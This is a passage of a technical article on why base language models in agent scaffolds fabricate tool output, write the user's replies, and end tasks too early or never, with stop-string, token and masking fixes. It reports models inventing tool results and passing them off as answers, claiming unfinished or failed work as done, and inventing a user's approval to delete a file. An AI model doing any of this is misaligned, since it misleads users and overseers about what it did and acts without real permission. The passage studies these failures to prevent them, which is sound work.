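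The habit helped the two mathematics models and apparently hurt the other two. Because a model may choose code for easier or harder problems, which could skew the comparison, Shao and colleagues also forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 41.6 to 22.2 percent. Other models, including the base version of OLMo2-7B, never wrote code on these problems unless forced. Base models thus differ greatly in how often they simulate a program and how well they do it.

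Memory may account for some of the accurate results. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems after reading the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. The Qwen model had evidently seen many of them in training. But Shao and colleagues found that it stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. Memory of the original answers can't explain that. When they retold a problem with a different story, the model stopped using code. They suspect that its pretraining data contained many worked solutions with code. If so, the model was continuing a familiar type of document.

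Further training doesn't necessarily remove the habit. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, and the share of answers with code rose from 65 to over 90 percent even when they assigned the rewards at random. When they rewarded correct answers, the share rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words. Rewarding correct answers made code less frequent in Qwen2.5-7B, which was worse with code. A reward that depends only on the final answer thus discourages invented output only where it leads to mistakes.

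### The same skill as a simulator

Developers also use this skill deliberately. A language world model is a language model that plays the part of the environment, so that an agent can practise without real tools. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, define its task as predicting the next observation:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1}\sim p_\theta(\,\cdot\mid d,\,h_t,\,a_t).$$

Here $d$ is a description of the environment, $h_t$ is the history so far and $a_t$ is the agent's action. When the scaffold fails to cut off a base model, the model samples from the same kind of distribution, but without the description.

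Simulation can be much cheaper than real tools. *ZeroSearch* (2025) trains search agents against a language model that imitates a search engine. For about 64,000 queries, the paper puts the cost of Google searches at $586.70 and of running a 3-billion-parameter simulator at $17.70.

A simulated training environment is useful only if its tool output is realistic. The simulator prompt in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* (2026) therefore calls for concrete, specific data, such as a file called "ProjectReport 2024 Q1.pdf" instead of "file1.txt". In an agent's own transcript, the same kind of detail makes an invented result hard to recognize. The prompt also requires the model to check first whether the requested tool exists and to return an error if it doesn't. A base model that keeps writing past its own command has no such instruction,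 and may well invent a successful result for a tool that doesn't exist.

Even capable post-trained models make mistakes when they simulate tools. *EnvSimBench* (2026) compares their predictions with the results of running the real code. In one case, a call added three wildlife sightings to a database, and the real code accepted all three. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that the database would reject them as duplicates entered within one minute of each other. The code had no such rule, and the sightings were more than 11 days apart. The invented rule is plausible because many real databases have one like it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 predicted success but got some of the stored values wrong.

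Errors of this kind become more likely over many steps. Long and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes `report.txt`. The command prints nothing, but a later attempt to read the file must fail. A simulator has to infer and track the deletion's effect, which the transcript never states. Their system therefore stores the state of the environment separately and checks each proposed change before accepting it. A base model that writes its own observations has only the transcript, so after enough steps it may describe files that could not exist together.

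### What agent training changes

Ordinary pretraining counts errors in predicting tool output like errors on any other text, but agent training usually ignores them. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to answer questions with a search engine. The model writes a query between two search tags. The scaffold stops generation at the closing tag, runs the search and inserts the retrieved passages between two information tags. The model then continues until it searches again or gives an answer, and it receives a reward if the answer is correct.

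This kind of training raises the probability of tokens in runs that did better than expected and lowers it in runs that did worse. If it were applied to the whole transcript, it would also change how likely the model is to write the retrieved Wikipedia passages. Jin and colleagues prevent this by masking the retrieved tokens.

They tested the mask on the base model Qwen2.5-7B with seven sets of questions. On average, the trained model gave exactly the right answer 43.1 percent of the time with the mask and 34.3 percent without it, and it did better with the mask on all seven sets. *ZeroSearch* reports a much smaller gain for Llama-3.2-3B, from 34.5 to 36.1 percent, so the benefit varies a good deal between set-ups.

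One explanation, from *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025), is that training on retrieved text teaches a model to generate outside content when it should be learning when and how to search. *R1-Searcher* (2025) likewise masks retrieved documents because the model isn't supposed to generate them. However, masking also helped in *SSRL* (2025), where the model acts as its own search engine and is supposed to write the results, so part of the benefit must have another source. Without masking, long passages of information may dominate the training signal, so that the few tokens containing a query or an answer have little effect.

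These experiments measured correct answers, so they don't show how much masking reduces invented tool output. Masking alone may not prevent it. In *Search-R1*, the scaffold always halts the model at the closing search tag and the mask excludes the text that follows, so nothing in the training teaches the model to stop there by itself. A base model therefore needs the scaffold to stop it. Fine-tuning on conversations does teach a model to stop, because the end-of-turn token after a tool call counts towards the training error.

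The *Search-R1* results also suggest that base models can learn to work within such a scaffold fairly easily. Jin and colleagues used tuned models for the comparisons without training because base models failed to follow the instructions. In training, tuned models started at a higher level and learned faster, but base models eventually earned about the same reward.

### Where to cut

The usual remedy comes from *ReAct*, a paper in which a language model alternates between reasoning and actions such as looking something up on Wikipedia. The earlier file search takes its labels "Thought", "Action" and "Observation" from that paper, along with the stop at "Observation:". In that example, the scaffold and the model's server would divide the work like this.

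1. The scaffold ends the prompt with "Thought:" and sends it to the model's server, along with a stop string made up of a line break and "Observation:".
2. The model writes its thought and the `grep` command, then starts a new line with "Observation:".
3. The server detects the stop string, ends generation and returns only the text before it.
4. The scaffold runs the command and adds "Observation: " and the real output to the transcript, followed by a new line with "Thought:". It then sends the longer text back to the model.

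The original ReAct code in LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, uses the same labels and stop string. The documentation for a later version, *create_react_agent*, says the stop string is there to prevent hallucination. The original ReAct program also numbered the entries. According to *ReAct 论文注解*, an annotated guide in Chinese, the first call stops at "Observation 1:", the second at "Observation 2:", and so on.

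A scaffold can also stop generation at the end of the action, as *Search-R1* and ASAP do with a closing tag. The model then never begins an observation, so this works whatever it would have written next. Many servers remove the stop string from the text they return, and the scaffold then has to put the closing tag back. Otherwise unclosed tags build up in the transcript, and a base model is likely to copy them. Willison, in *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*, asks the model to end each action with the word "PAUSE" instead of a tag. A tuned model will normally end its turn there, but a base model may carry on unless the scaffold also uses "PAUSE" as a stop string.

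If the server can't stop at a chosen string, the parser can still keep the first complete action and discard the rest. Nothing the model writes later can change that action, so the extra text only wastes tokens.

### How the cut can fail

A stop string is text, but the model generates tokens, whose boundaries may not match the string's. "Observation:" may consist of several tokens, and a line break may share a token with the character before it, such as a closing bracket. A server that looks for one fixed sequence of tokens will miss the same text when the model divides it differently. A more reliable server converts the tokens to text and searches that. If it streams the text, it also has to hold back anything that could be the start of a stop string, such as "Obser", until later tokens complete the string or rule it out.

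The model may also use a label that doesn't match the stop string. A base model that has seen many programming tutorials might write "Output:" or "Result:" instead of "Observation:". If the labels are numbered, a wrong number also prevents a match. Indentation can matter too. The code listing in Supermodel Tools' *_stop()* shows a LangChain agent class with two stop strings, one with the label after a line break and the other with the label after a line break and a tab. A few worked examples in the prompt help because a base model tends to copy the labels it sees.

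The opposite mistake is to cut text that the model had good reason to write. Suppose the task is to repair an agent program and the model wants to run this search:

```
grep -rn "Observation:" .
```

If the stop string is the bare label, the server cuts the command after the first quotation mark, and the shell receives a fragment that it can't run. The line break in the usual stop string prevents this. Supermodel Tools shows another LangChain agent that stops at the label with no line break. That version catches a result that the model starts on the same line as its action, but it also cuts commands like the one above. Closing tags cause a similar problem when the model has to write a file that contains the tag. A rare string makes accidental matches less likely, but it may also be harder for a base model to reproduce.

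Some models don't support stop strings. In the forum thread *React Agent with GPT-5*, a ReAct agent fails with an error because GPT-5 rejects the setting. A server that silently ignored it would do more harm, because the model could go on to invent a tool result without the developer noticing. LangChain's documentation suggests switching off the stop string for models that don't support it. This avoids the error but removes the protection against invented results, unless the scaffold trims the text afterwards. Sometimes the scaffold's developers leave the stop string out. A LangChain contributor, mackong (2024), in *langchain[patch]: add stop for various non-openai agents*, had to add it to several of the library's agents.

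A space at the end of the prompt or the stop string can cause trouble. In most vocabularies, a space belongs to the same token as the word after it. If the prompt ends with "Thought:", the model can continue with a token for a space and "I", as it would in ordinary text. If the prompt ends with "Thought: ", the model has to continue with a word that lacks its usual space. This is rare in training data and can lead to odd spacing or a worse choice of words. If the stop string ends with a space, the server won't find it until the model has begun the invented result, and will miss it if the result starts on a new line. LangChain's code avoids both problems by ending the prompt at the colon and removing the space from the stop string.

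### Thirteen models without a stop sequence

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 models in a ReAct loop with simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. The scaffold had no stop sequence, so a model could write both an action and a line beginning "Final Answer:" in one completion. The parser checked for the final answer first, so when both appeared, the run ended before the tool ran.

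In the file search, this parser would accept an invented match in `config/app.ini` as the final answer, even if the model had just written the correct `grep` command.

Gurram's main count covers 1,350 runs of nine proprietary models, and no tool ran in 469 of them. In 462 of those 469, the model had written an action and a final answer in the same completion. Some of these answers had only placeholders where the values should be. A language model that Gurram used as a judge found invented results in 272 of the 469 runs.

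The rate varied widely between models. By a stricter automatic rule, which misses about a third of the cases the judge found, Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B reported invented tool results in 42.5 percent of its runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash in 38.5 percent, and GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B in none. Changing the interface removed much of the problem for Qwen2.5-14B, which called a tool in 61 percent of its runs in this scaffold and in 93.5 percent with native function calling, where the model uses its own built-in format for tool calls.

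The simulated tools probably did not cause the problem. In a smaller test, Gurram ran four OpenAI models on the same 80 tasks with simulated and with real tools. The models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8 percent of the simulated runs and 11.6 percent of the real ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

An evaluator who checks only the final answer can easily miss invented results. The benchmark's stored references mostly describe the task and don't contain the correct values, so a crude comparison of words can accept an invented weather report for Mumbai because it mentions Mumbai. That comparison rated 63.4 percent of Gemini-2.0-Flash's answers as correct, but the score fell to 5.6 percent when Gurram checked which tools had run and what they had returned.

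The study doesn't show how often base models do this. The nine proprietary models and Hermes-3 are all post-trained. Gurram lists the three Qwen2.5 models without the word "Instruct", which Qwen adds to the names of its tuned versions, but doesn't call them base models either. The 14-billion-parameter model's success with native function calling suggests that it was a tuned version. The results do show that post-trained models can still invent tool output when the scaffold lets them go straight from an action to an answer. A base model is even less constrained, because it hasn't learned to end its turn after a tool call.

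### What a stop sequence cannot remove

Stopping generation at "Observation:" fails when the model skips that label and goes directly from its action to a final answer. Gurram suggests stopping right after the action, rejecting any final answer that follows an unexecuted action, or switching to native function calling. The first two changes would deal with nearly all of the 469 runs, since almost every one contained an action the scaffold could have run.

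They would not help if the model never asked for a tool. Many documents in the pretraining data were written by people who knew the subject well enough to answer questions without looking anything up. A base model may therefore confidently answer a question about a server's port without searching. A scaffold can refuse an answer until at least one command has run, but it can't make the model choose a useful command. Training can have more effect. In *Search-R1*, the base model Qwen2.5-7B made more searches as training went on, although it was rewarded only for correct answers.

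Guesses in the model's thoughts also stay in the transcript, because no stop sequence applies to them. A real observation can correct them if the model takes it into account.

Models don't always do so. In another of Gurram's experiments, the scaffold changed one argument of the first tool call after the model had written it, for example from London to Manchester. The model then received the result for the wrong city and could have noticed the mismatch and repeated the call. The altered call ran without errors on 277 tasks that the same model had solved when nothing was changed, and the model failed 186 of them. The models seldom repeated the call with the right argument. This test is demanding because the result looked normal, but a person who had asked about London would probably have noticed.

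*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes a simpler case, in which an agent's last action had no effect. The agent gets the lowest score if it carries on as though the action had worked, and the highest if it recognizes the failure and adapts. Pretraining may encourage agents to carry on, because tutorials mostly show commands that succeeded, and each step usually depends on the success of the last one.

All seven models in Gurram's altered-call experiment were tuned, so the failure isn't limited to base models. Base models also don't always ignore what they are told, since they improved with GPT-4's comments in the MINT experiments. Those comments pointed out mistakes directly, whereas a model has to work out for itself what went wrong from a search result or an error message.

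## Why does it run on into the user's turn?

Pretraining teaches a base model where documents end, but not to stop after a single message. So after writing the agent's answer, the model tends to write the user's label and then the user's reply.

Unlike invented tool output, which follows a command, an invented user line usually follows a message to the user, such as a final answer or a request for clarification. No tool result is due at that point, so a scaffold that stops generation only at "Observation:" may let the model keep generating for a long time.

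### How many turns it writes

Take a transcript with two speakers. Suppose that whenever one of them finishes a message, the model ends the text with probability $p$ and otherwise starts the other speaker's message. The number of further turns $N$ then follows a geometric distribution:

$$P(N=n)=(1-p)^n\,p,\qquad E[N]=\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If $p$ is 0.02, the model stops right after its own message 2 percent of the time. On average it writes $0.98/0.02=49$ further turns, about 25 of them for the user. At 40 tokens a turn, that is 1,960 tokens. With ASAP's limit of 2,048 tokens per step and nothing else to cut it off, the model would hit the limit about a third of the time.

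A $p$ of 0.02 is correct for a corpus in which conversations average 50 messages, and better pretraining would only bring the model closer to the true figure. To stop after its own message nine times out of ten, the model would need a $p$ of 0.9, which is far too high for most written dialogue.

A base model is more likely to stop after "Thanks, that solved it" than after a question. Worked examples in the prompt probably make it less likely to stop, because after three solved problems and a solution to the fourth, a fifth problem is a likely continuation. The examples that help the model keep to a format can therefore also make it more likely to write the next request.

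### End of text and end of turn

Chat software avoids the problem by watching for the end-of-turn token. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists three kinds of ending for Llama 3.1:

| Token | What it marks |
|---|---|
| End-of-text | The end of the whole text. Only base models generate it. |
| End-of-turn | The model has finished responding to the user. |
| End-of-message | The model has paused so that the scaffold can run a tool. |

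The tuned model ends a tool call with the end-of-message token if the system prompt specifies a code environment, and with the end-of-turn token otherwise. A scaffold that checks for only one of these tokens can therefore miss the end of a call.

The base models have a much simpler prompt, with an opening token followed by the text. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* describes them as having "no prompt format".

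Llama 2 had no separate end-of-turn token. According to the Llama 2 entry in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the tokens that open and close a sequence also separate the messages in a conversation. A base Llama 2 model has therefore at least learned to produce the token that chat software uses to detect the end of a turn, although it learned to produce it at the ends of documents.

### Role tokens that the model never learned

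Putting the base model's prompt into the chat template is a poor way to solve this problem with Llama 3, because the template depends on tokens that the base model never learned. In the documentation for its fine-tuning library torchtune, PyTorch describes these tokens as untrained and recommends the plain prompt for the base model. The description of *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*, a repaired copy of the smallest model, lists three tokens whose weights were originally zero: the end-of-turn token and the two tokens that surround a role name.

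Zero weights cause trouble both when the model reads a token and when it might write one. On the reading side, the words "user" and "assistant" still have their ordinary meanings, but the markers that should set them apart from the message carry no information. On the writing side, the model gives each token $w$ a score

$$s_w=e_w\cdot h,$$

where $h$ is the model's internal vector at the current position and $e_w$ holds the token's output weights. If $e_w$ is all zeros, the score is 0 at every position, so the model can't raise it where a message ends.

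Untrained tokens more often end up with very low scores. Whenever another token is correct, a simple training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $e_w$ by $-\eta\,p_w h$, where $p_w$ is the probability the model gave $w$. A token that is never correct gets only these changes. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain that all such tokens move in a similar direction, away from the average output vector, so the model can reliably give them highly negative scores. They also tested suspicious tokens with repetitive prompts that would make a model very likely to produce an ordinary token. In Llama 3 8B, 556 of the 2,540 tokens tested stayed below a probability of 1 percent.

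Other base models may have had more training on their special tokens. Land and Bartolo found that some tokens they expected to be untrained, such as those for masking, had apparently occurred in the training data. They suspect that the tokens came from code repositories and guides about language models. Some developers, such as Qwen, train chat tokens on purpose. In the *Olmo 3* trials, base models even produced such tokens where they were unwanted. Developers therefore have to check each model before relying on its template.

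The repaired Llama model gives the three tokens the average weights of all the others. This is meant to prevent numerical errors in fine-tuning, but because all three now have the same weights, the model can't tell the end of a turn from the start of a role name until further training separates them. *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* (Han, 2024) recommends using the template with the tuned model, or training the base model's token weights along with the rest. An answer in the forum thread *How to convert from base to instruct* adds that editing the configuration files doesn't teach a model to end its turn. The training examples have to contain the end-of-turn token, and the training loss has to include it.

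Ordinary text labels usually suit an untuned model better than a chat template. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, used reinforcement learning to train ten base models on mathematics problems. In early trials, complex prompts often led the weaker models to produce large amounts of irrelevant or nonsensical text, so Zeng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models a prompt with the labels "Question:" and "Answer:". The complex prompt used a chat template and also asked for a boxed final answer, so the trials don't show how much of the problem came from the template.

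### When the scaffold misses the ending

A tuned model can show the same symptom even though it has learned to end its turn. Llama 3's chat models end a message with the end-of-turn token, 128009, but some software checked only for the end-of-text token, 128001, and so kept generating text. In the forum thread *Update needed to stop infinite generation*, one user reports that changing the setting to 128009 fixed the problem completely. Another set the end-of-turn token as a stop condition and still saw repetition.

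Forgather's *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria* explains why this mistake is easy to make with Hugging Face's Transformers library. After generating each token, the library checks whether it is a stop token. Three files in a model's folder can name stop tokens, but the library normally uses only the generation settings file. A developer who adds a chat template may update the other two files and leave the old stop token in that one. If no file names a stop token, the model runs to the length limit. For a base model with an added chat template, Forgather recommends listing both the original end-of-text token and the new end-of-turn token.

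The raw output usually shows whether the model or the software is at fault, but many programs hide special tokens, so the developer may have to make them visible first. If more text follows an end-of-turn token, the software didn't stop there when it should have. If the model goes straight from its answer to another speaker's label, it never produced an end-of-turn token, and adding end tokens to the software's list won't help.

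Faulty fine-tuning can also produce a model that never outputs an end token. Training programs often fill short examples with padding tokens and exclude these from the training error. Han describes how, if the padding and end tokens share an ID, the program also excludes the real end tokens, so the model gets no training in when to stop. Its raw output can then look like that of an untuned base model, although the cause is a single setting in the training program.

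### Three rules that make a base model answer

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, showed how small a change can make a base model act more like an assistant. They left the weights of Llama-2-7B untouched and adjusted its next-token probabilities with three handwritten rules:

1. The score of the end token rises by 0.06 with each token of the response.
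2. Fifteen words and symbols get a fixed bonus or penalty. The word "should" loses 6 points, for instance, and the angle bracket that opens a role label loses 4.
3. Every token that has already appeared in the response loses 1.5 points.

If $r(w,x)$ is the total score for token $w$ after text $x$, the adjusted probability is

$$p_a(w\mid x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,e^{r(w,x)}.$$

After $n$ tokens, the first rule multiplies the odds of ending the text by $e^{0.06n}$. In the earlier example, this rule alone would raise the probability of ending from 2 percent to about 29 percent after 50 tokens and 89 percent after 100.

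Hewitt and colleagues compared each version with a copy of the same model that they had fine-tuned on 1,030 pairs of instructions and responses. A language model judged which answer was better, with a correction for length. Equally good models would each win 50 percent of the time.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Wins against the tuned copy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 2.4 |
| With all three rules | 24.4 |
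| Without the rising end score | 10.4 |
| Without the fixed bonuses and penalties | 16.3 |
| Without the repetition penalty | 14.3 |

Removing the rising end score did the most damage. Even without it, the model had some protection against running on, because the 4-point penalty on the angle bracket cuts the odds of starting a new role label by a factor of about 55.

The rules didn't make the model a good assistant. It still lost three quarters of the comparisons, and Hewitt and colleagues thought only one of the three sample answers they printed was really good. They also tested the rules only on Llama-2-7B, whose pretraining data might have included instructions.

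Their other experiments are stronger evidence that base models already know much of what an assistant needs. They fine-tuned models on responses without the instructions. Llama-2-7B tuned this way won 43.3 percent of its comparisons with a copy tuned on both. OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining, won 43.7 percent after the same training, up from 4.7 percent before it. The models had apparently learned in pretraining which response fits which instruction. Even without tuning, Llama-2-7B gave the right response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent for the copy tuned on both.

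Learning to stop isn't enough by itself. Hewitt and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on chess games that each finished with the end token. That model won only 2.1 percent of its comparisons, because it answered almost every request with a chess game.

The agent runs of Qin and colleagues are consistent with this. Over the pretraining stage that added instruction data but no trajectories, the share of their internal model's turns that the parser could read rose from 88.81 to 99.41 percent, and the share of valid tool calls rose from 79.78 to 97.06 percent. The learning rate also fell during the stage, so the instruction data may not explain the whole improvement. At the end of the stage, the model still solved only 10.15 percent of the tasks, so it had learned to produce well-formed turns long before it could reliably do the work.

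### Prompts that decide whether it answers at all

A base model can also continue the user's turn before it has answered anything, by extending the question or adding more questions. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how the prompt affects this. They gave six base models 500 math questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output, regardless of quality, tried to answer the question or merely continued the text.

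Each model received the questions without a template, in Qwen's chat template, and in the "R1 template", which describes a conversation between a user and an assistant in plain words and asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than without a template. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of all the models, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that it is nearly a pure base model. The three Qwen2.5 models did best without a template, answering every question.

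The wrong template can also ruin a base model's score. The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. If so, a bare question would look like the start of a familiar document, and adding a template would make it look less familiar. The scores alone don't distinguish wrong answers from outputs that the grading program couldn't read.

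Reinforcement learning reversed the damage. When Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, it reached about 40 percent with every template, given a suitable set of questions. With the R1 template, that set had to be broad. The template had evidently kept the model from using an ability it already had, although the training may also have taught it something new.

A model that answers a question may go on to write the next question. Liu and colleagues' judge didn't check for this, but Zeng and colleagues tracked how often outputs reached the length limit. They report that base models often fail to stop properly early in training. Later, most models reached the limit in fewer than 5 percent of cases, although the reward depended only on correct answers. A model that runs on into another problem probably gives fewer answers that the grading program can mark as correct,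 so this reward may indirectly train models to stop. The length-limit figure overstates how often models write another turn, because it also counts repetitive text and unfinished reasoning.

### What the cut leaves behind

A scaffold for a base model can add the user's label to its stop strings and also treat the end-of-text token as an ending. In the file search, a stop at a new line with "Request:" would have removed the invented question about the log level. It would miss a variant such as "User:", and it can't catch the same idea in the model's own thought:

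```
Thought: That is the port. The user will also want the log level.
```

The next command may then be a search that nobody asked for. The scaffold could detect this only by comparing each action with the original task.

Running on into the user's turn is more dangerous when the model invents the user's approval. Suppose the agent asks whether it may delete an old settings file, and the model continues with "Yes, go ahead" on the same line. If the scaffold keeps this text, the model may treat it as permission at every later step. A scaffold can prevent this by accepting approval only through a channel that the model can't write to.

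Even a realistic invented reply is a poor substitute for the user's own. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that tuned assistants simulate users poorly, and that better assistants do it worse. When models trained to simulate users took the user's place, GPT-4o's performance in coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6 to 57.4 percent. A base model may imitate a user's style better than a tuned assistant, but it still has no access to what this particular user wants.

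Cutting the output at the user's label can also leave the scaffold with no command to run, if the model writes a thought and then goes straight to that label. The scaffold can add the action label and call the model again, but it can't choose the command itself.

A rule that forces an ending can cut off a message the model would have finished. After 200 tokens, Hewitt and colleagues' first rule multiplies the odds of ending by about 163,000. If the base model gave the end token a one-in-a-million chance mid-sentence, the rule would raise it to about 14 percent. All the responses in their tests ended before 250 tokens, which is enough for short answers but too short for many source file edits. Requiring a closing tag is safer for an agent, because the parser can then reject an unfinished edit before the scaffold applies it.

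## Why does it end the task too early, or never?

A message ends when its format is complete, but the agent has to judge after every observation whether the work is done and the run should end. If so, it must signal this in the form the scaffold expects, which in ASAP is a submit tag. Some base models submit before they have changed anything, and others keep exploring until they run out of steps.

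One simple flaw could produce both errors. Suppose the model writes the submit tag with the same probability $q$ at every step, whatever the state of the work. The chance that it submits within $n$ steps is then

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 0.01, only 26 percent of runs end in a submission within 30 steps. If $q$ is 0.1, 96 percent do, but 41 percent of runs end within the first five steps, when the agent has probably not found the fault yet. A prompt that makes the tag more likely at every step therefore leaves fewer runs unfinished but ends more of them too early. To reduce both errors, the probability of the tag has to depend on whether the work is done.

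### Two opposite errors

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies agent failures, defines both errors. In a "premature termination", the agent stops before its output meets the task's requirements. In a "termination miss", it keeps reasoning or calling tools after producing its final answer. An agent that searches a project until the step limit without fixing anything makes neither error by these definitions. It is right not to submit, because it hasn't done the work.

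Tuned models can stop far too early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which qwen3.7-max was given a research project and, after four turns and about 65 seconds, had a hypothesis but no code. It wrote that it was ready for the next instruction and ended its turn, and the run scored zero. In a chat, a user would have told it to continue. A base model is less likely to stop and wait for instructions, but it may stop after suggesting a cause, because its training data includes many forum threads that end at that point.

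A weak agent may fail by never ending the task, and a strong one by ending it too early. *CURA* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, reports that an agent with a 7-billion-parameter model reached the 100-step limit in 147 runs. A stronger agent failed 71 tasks, of which it claimed to have completed 64 and ran out of steps in only six.

### How base models end their runs

Qin and colleagues compared how two base models and their tuned versions finished their runs on SWE-bench Verified. The result of each run is a patch that lists the agent's changes to the project's files, and an empty patch lists none.

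| Percentage of runs | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, tuned | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit submission | 20.57 | 52.17 | 26.81 | 89.02 |
| Empty patch | 22.63 | 13.04 | 34.67 | 1.60 |
| Bug fixed | 34.23 | 49.40 | 37.70 | 74.00 |

The differences aren't purely an effect of post-training, because the base models used the ASAP scaffold, with its reference prefix and 30-step limit, while the tuned models used the original SWE-agent scaffold. A base model that would have submitted at step 35 therefore counts as never submitting.

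Both base models fixed the bug in more runs than they submitted, so they left some correct patches unsubmitted. Even if every patch the Qwen model submitted was correct, at least 13.7 percent of its runs ended with a correct patch it never submitted. That is 40 percent of its successes. For MiMo, the same calculation gives at least 29 percent. The true shares are probably higher, since some submitted patches must have been wrong.

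The Qwen model most often ended a run with edits but no submission. It left a non-empty patch in about 77 percent of runs and submitted in about 21 percent, so at least 57 percent of its runs ended this way. At least 39 percent of MiMo's runs did too. Few of these runs ended because of loops. In a smaller sample of 300 runs per model, ASAP stopped 3 percent of the Qwen model's runs and 8 percent of MiMo's for repeating an action. Most of the other unsubmitted runs probably reached the step limit.

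MiMo's empty patches are a different problem. Qin and colleagues found that the model often explored for a long time without starting to edit. In the smaller sample, 63.3 percent of its non-empty patches were correct, compared with 43.6 percent for the Qwen model, which edited more readily. Pushing MiMo to edit sooner might produce more fixes but also more careless patches.

Fewer runs seem to end with nothing usable after a model is trained on agent trajectories. Qin and colleagues' internal model produced a patch that could be applied to the project in 36.33 percent of runs before this training and 63.88 percent after the stage that introduced it. The scaffold could already parse almost all of the model's turns, so better formatting can't explain much of the gain. The same stage also lengthened the model's context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, which may have helped.

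### Finishing the run or finishing the task

ASAP rejects the first empty submission with a hint, which gives the model another chance to finish the task. It accepts a second empty submission as an empty patch. The rule checks only whether a file has changed, so an irrelevant edit would pass. Qin and colleagues tested the layout and the prefix separately, but not this rule, so its effect on the scores is unclear. The empty patches in the table are those that remained with the rule in place.

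A scaffold can also require evidence that the work is complete before it lets the agent stop. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested such a rule on tool-using agents that began with a task partly done. The agents stopped too early in none of 66 runs with the rule, compared with 40 of 66 under another controller. On three types of fault that were new to the system, the rule cut early stops from 6 of 18 runs to none. But properly supported completions hardly changed, at 31 of 36 with the rule and 30 of 36 without it, so preventing an agent from stopping doesn't ensure that it can do the remaining work.

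Reminders address the opposite error, in which the model never ends the task. Wang and colleagues added MINT's count of remaining steps to keep models from calling tools forever, but they did not measure its effect. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports that without a similar count, agents tended to use all 120 of their commands exploring and submit nothing. A reminder can help finish a task if it gets the model to start editing while there is still time, but if the model can't find the fault, it may only produce a bad patch sooner.

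Models can also copy the reminders. In one MINT run, the tuned CodeLLaMA 34B ended its message by writing that four steps were left. The scaffold's real reminder followed immediately and showed three. A base model may well do the same, since it tends to continue any pattern in the transcript. The scaffold can prevent this by using the start of the reminder as a stop string.

Forcing a final answer guarantees a result to grade, even if the result is bad. On the last turn, MINT's scaffold tells the model to propose a solution. In one run, the tuned Vicuna 13B had written four programs that all failed with the same syntax error. On its last turn, it called a function "the correct solution" even though it had never managed to run it. Forcing an answer is most useful when the agent has already found what it needs and only has to state it. It helps little with a bug fix if the scaffold collects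 the patch anyway, because submitting the patch doesn't change it.

With a hard limit, the run is certain to end, whatever the state of the task. *SWE-smith* (2025), which creates training tasks for coding agents, shows how much this state can vary. It sorts failed runs that hit a limit by how far the agent got:

- The agent changed no source file and ran no tests, so it was still looking for the relevant code.
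- The agent ran tests but changed no source file, so it was still trying to reproduce the bug.
- The agent changed source files, but missed some of the right ones or made the wrong edits.

A scaffold can still collect an agent's edits when the agent runs out of budget. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo, a tuned model, $4 for each of 2,294 bugs, enough for roughly 30 to 40 turns. If the money ran out, the scaffold submitted the existing edits. The model fixed 286 bugs. It submitted 93 percent of these fixes itself, within the budget, but only 69 percent of all runs ended that way. By these figures, about 17 percent of the runs that the model ended itself succeeded, compared with about 3 percent of the others.

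Running out of steps is a weaker sign of failure for base models than for GPT-4 Turbo. In ASAP, at least 17 percent of the Qwen model's unsubmitted runs fixed the bug, as did at least 15 percent of MiMo's. The comparison is rough, because the models are years apart and SWE-bench Verified is a selected part of the older benchmark. But an evaluator who threw away unsubmitted work would greatly underestimate these base models. Collecting unsubmitted patches automatically helps a user less, because the user has no hidden tests to show which ones are correct.

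Raising the limit on turns or spending helps some models more than others. In MINT, the base CodeLLaMA 34B solved 16.2 percent of tasks with a limit of two turns, 23.0 percent with three, 25.9 percent with four and 28.2 percent with five. The base LLaMA-2 13B peaked at 15.5 percent with three turns and fell to 14.5 percent with five. Yang and colleagues suspected that raising GPT-4 Turbo's spending limit would have helped little, since its successful runs took a median of 12 steps and its unsuccessful ones averaged 21.

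### Does it lack the convention or the judgement?

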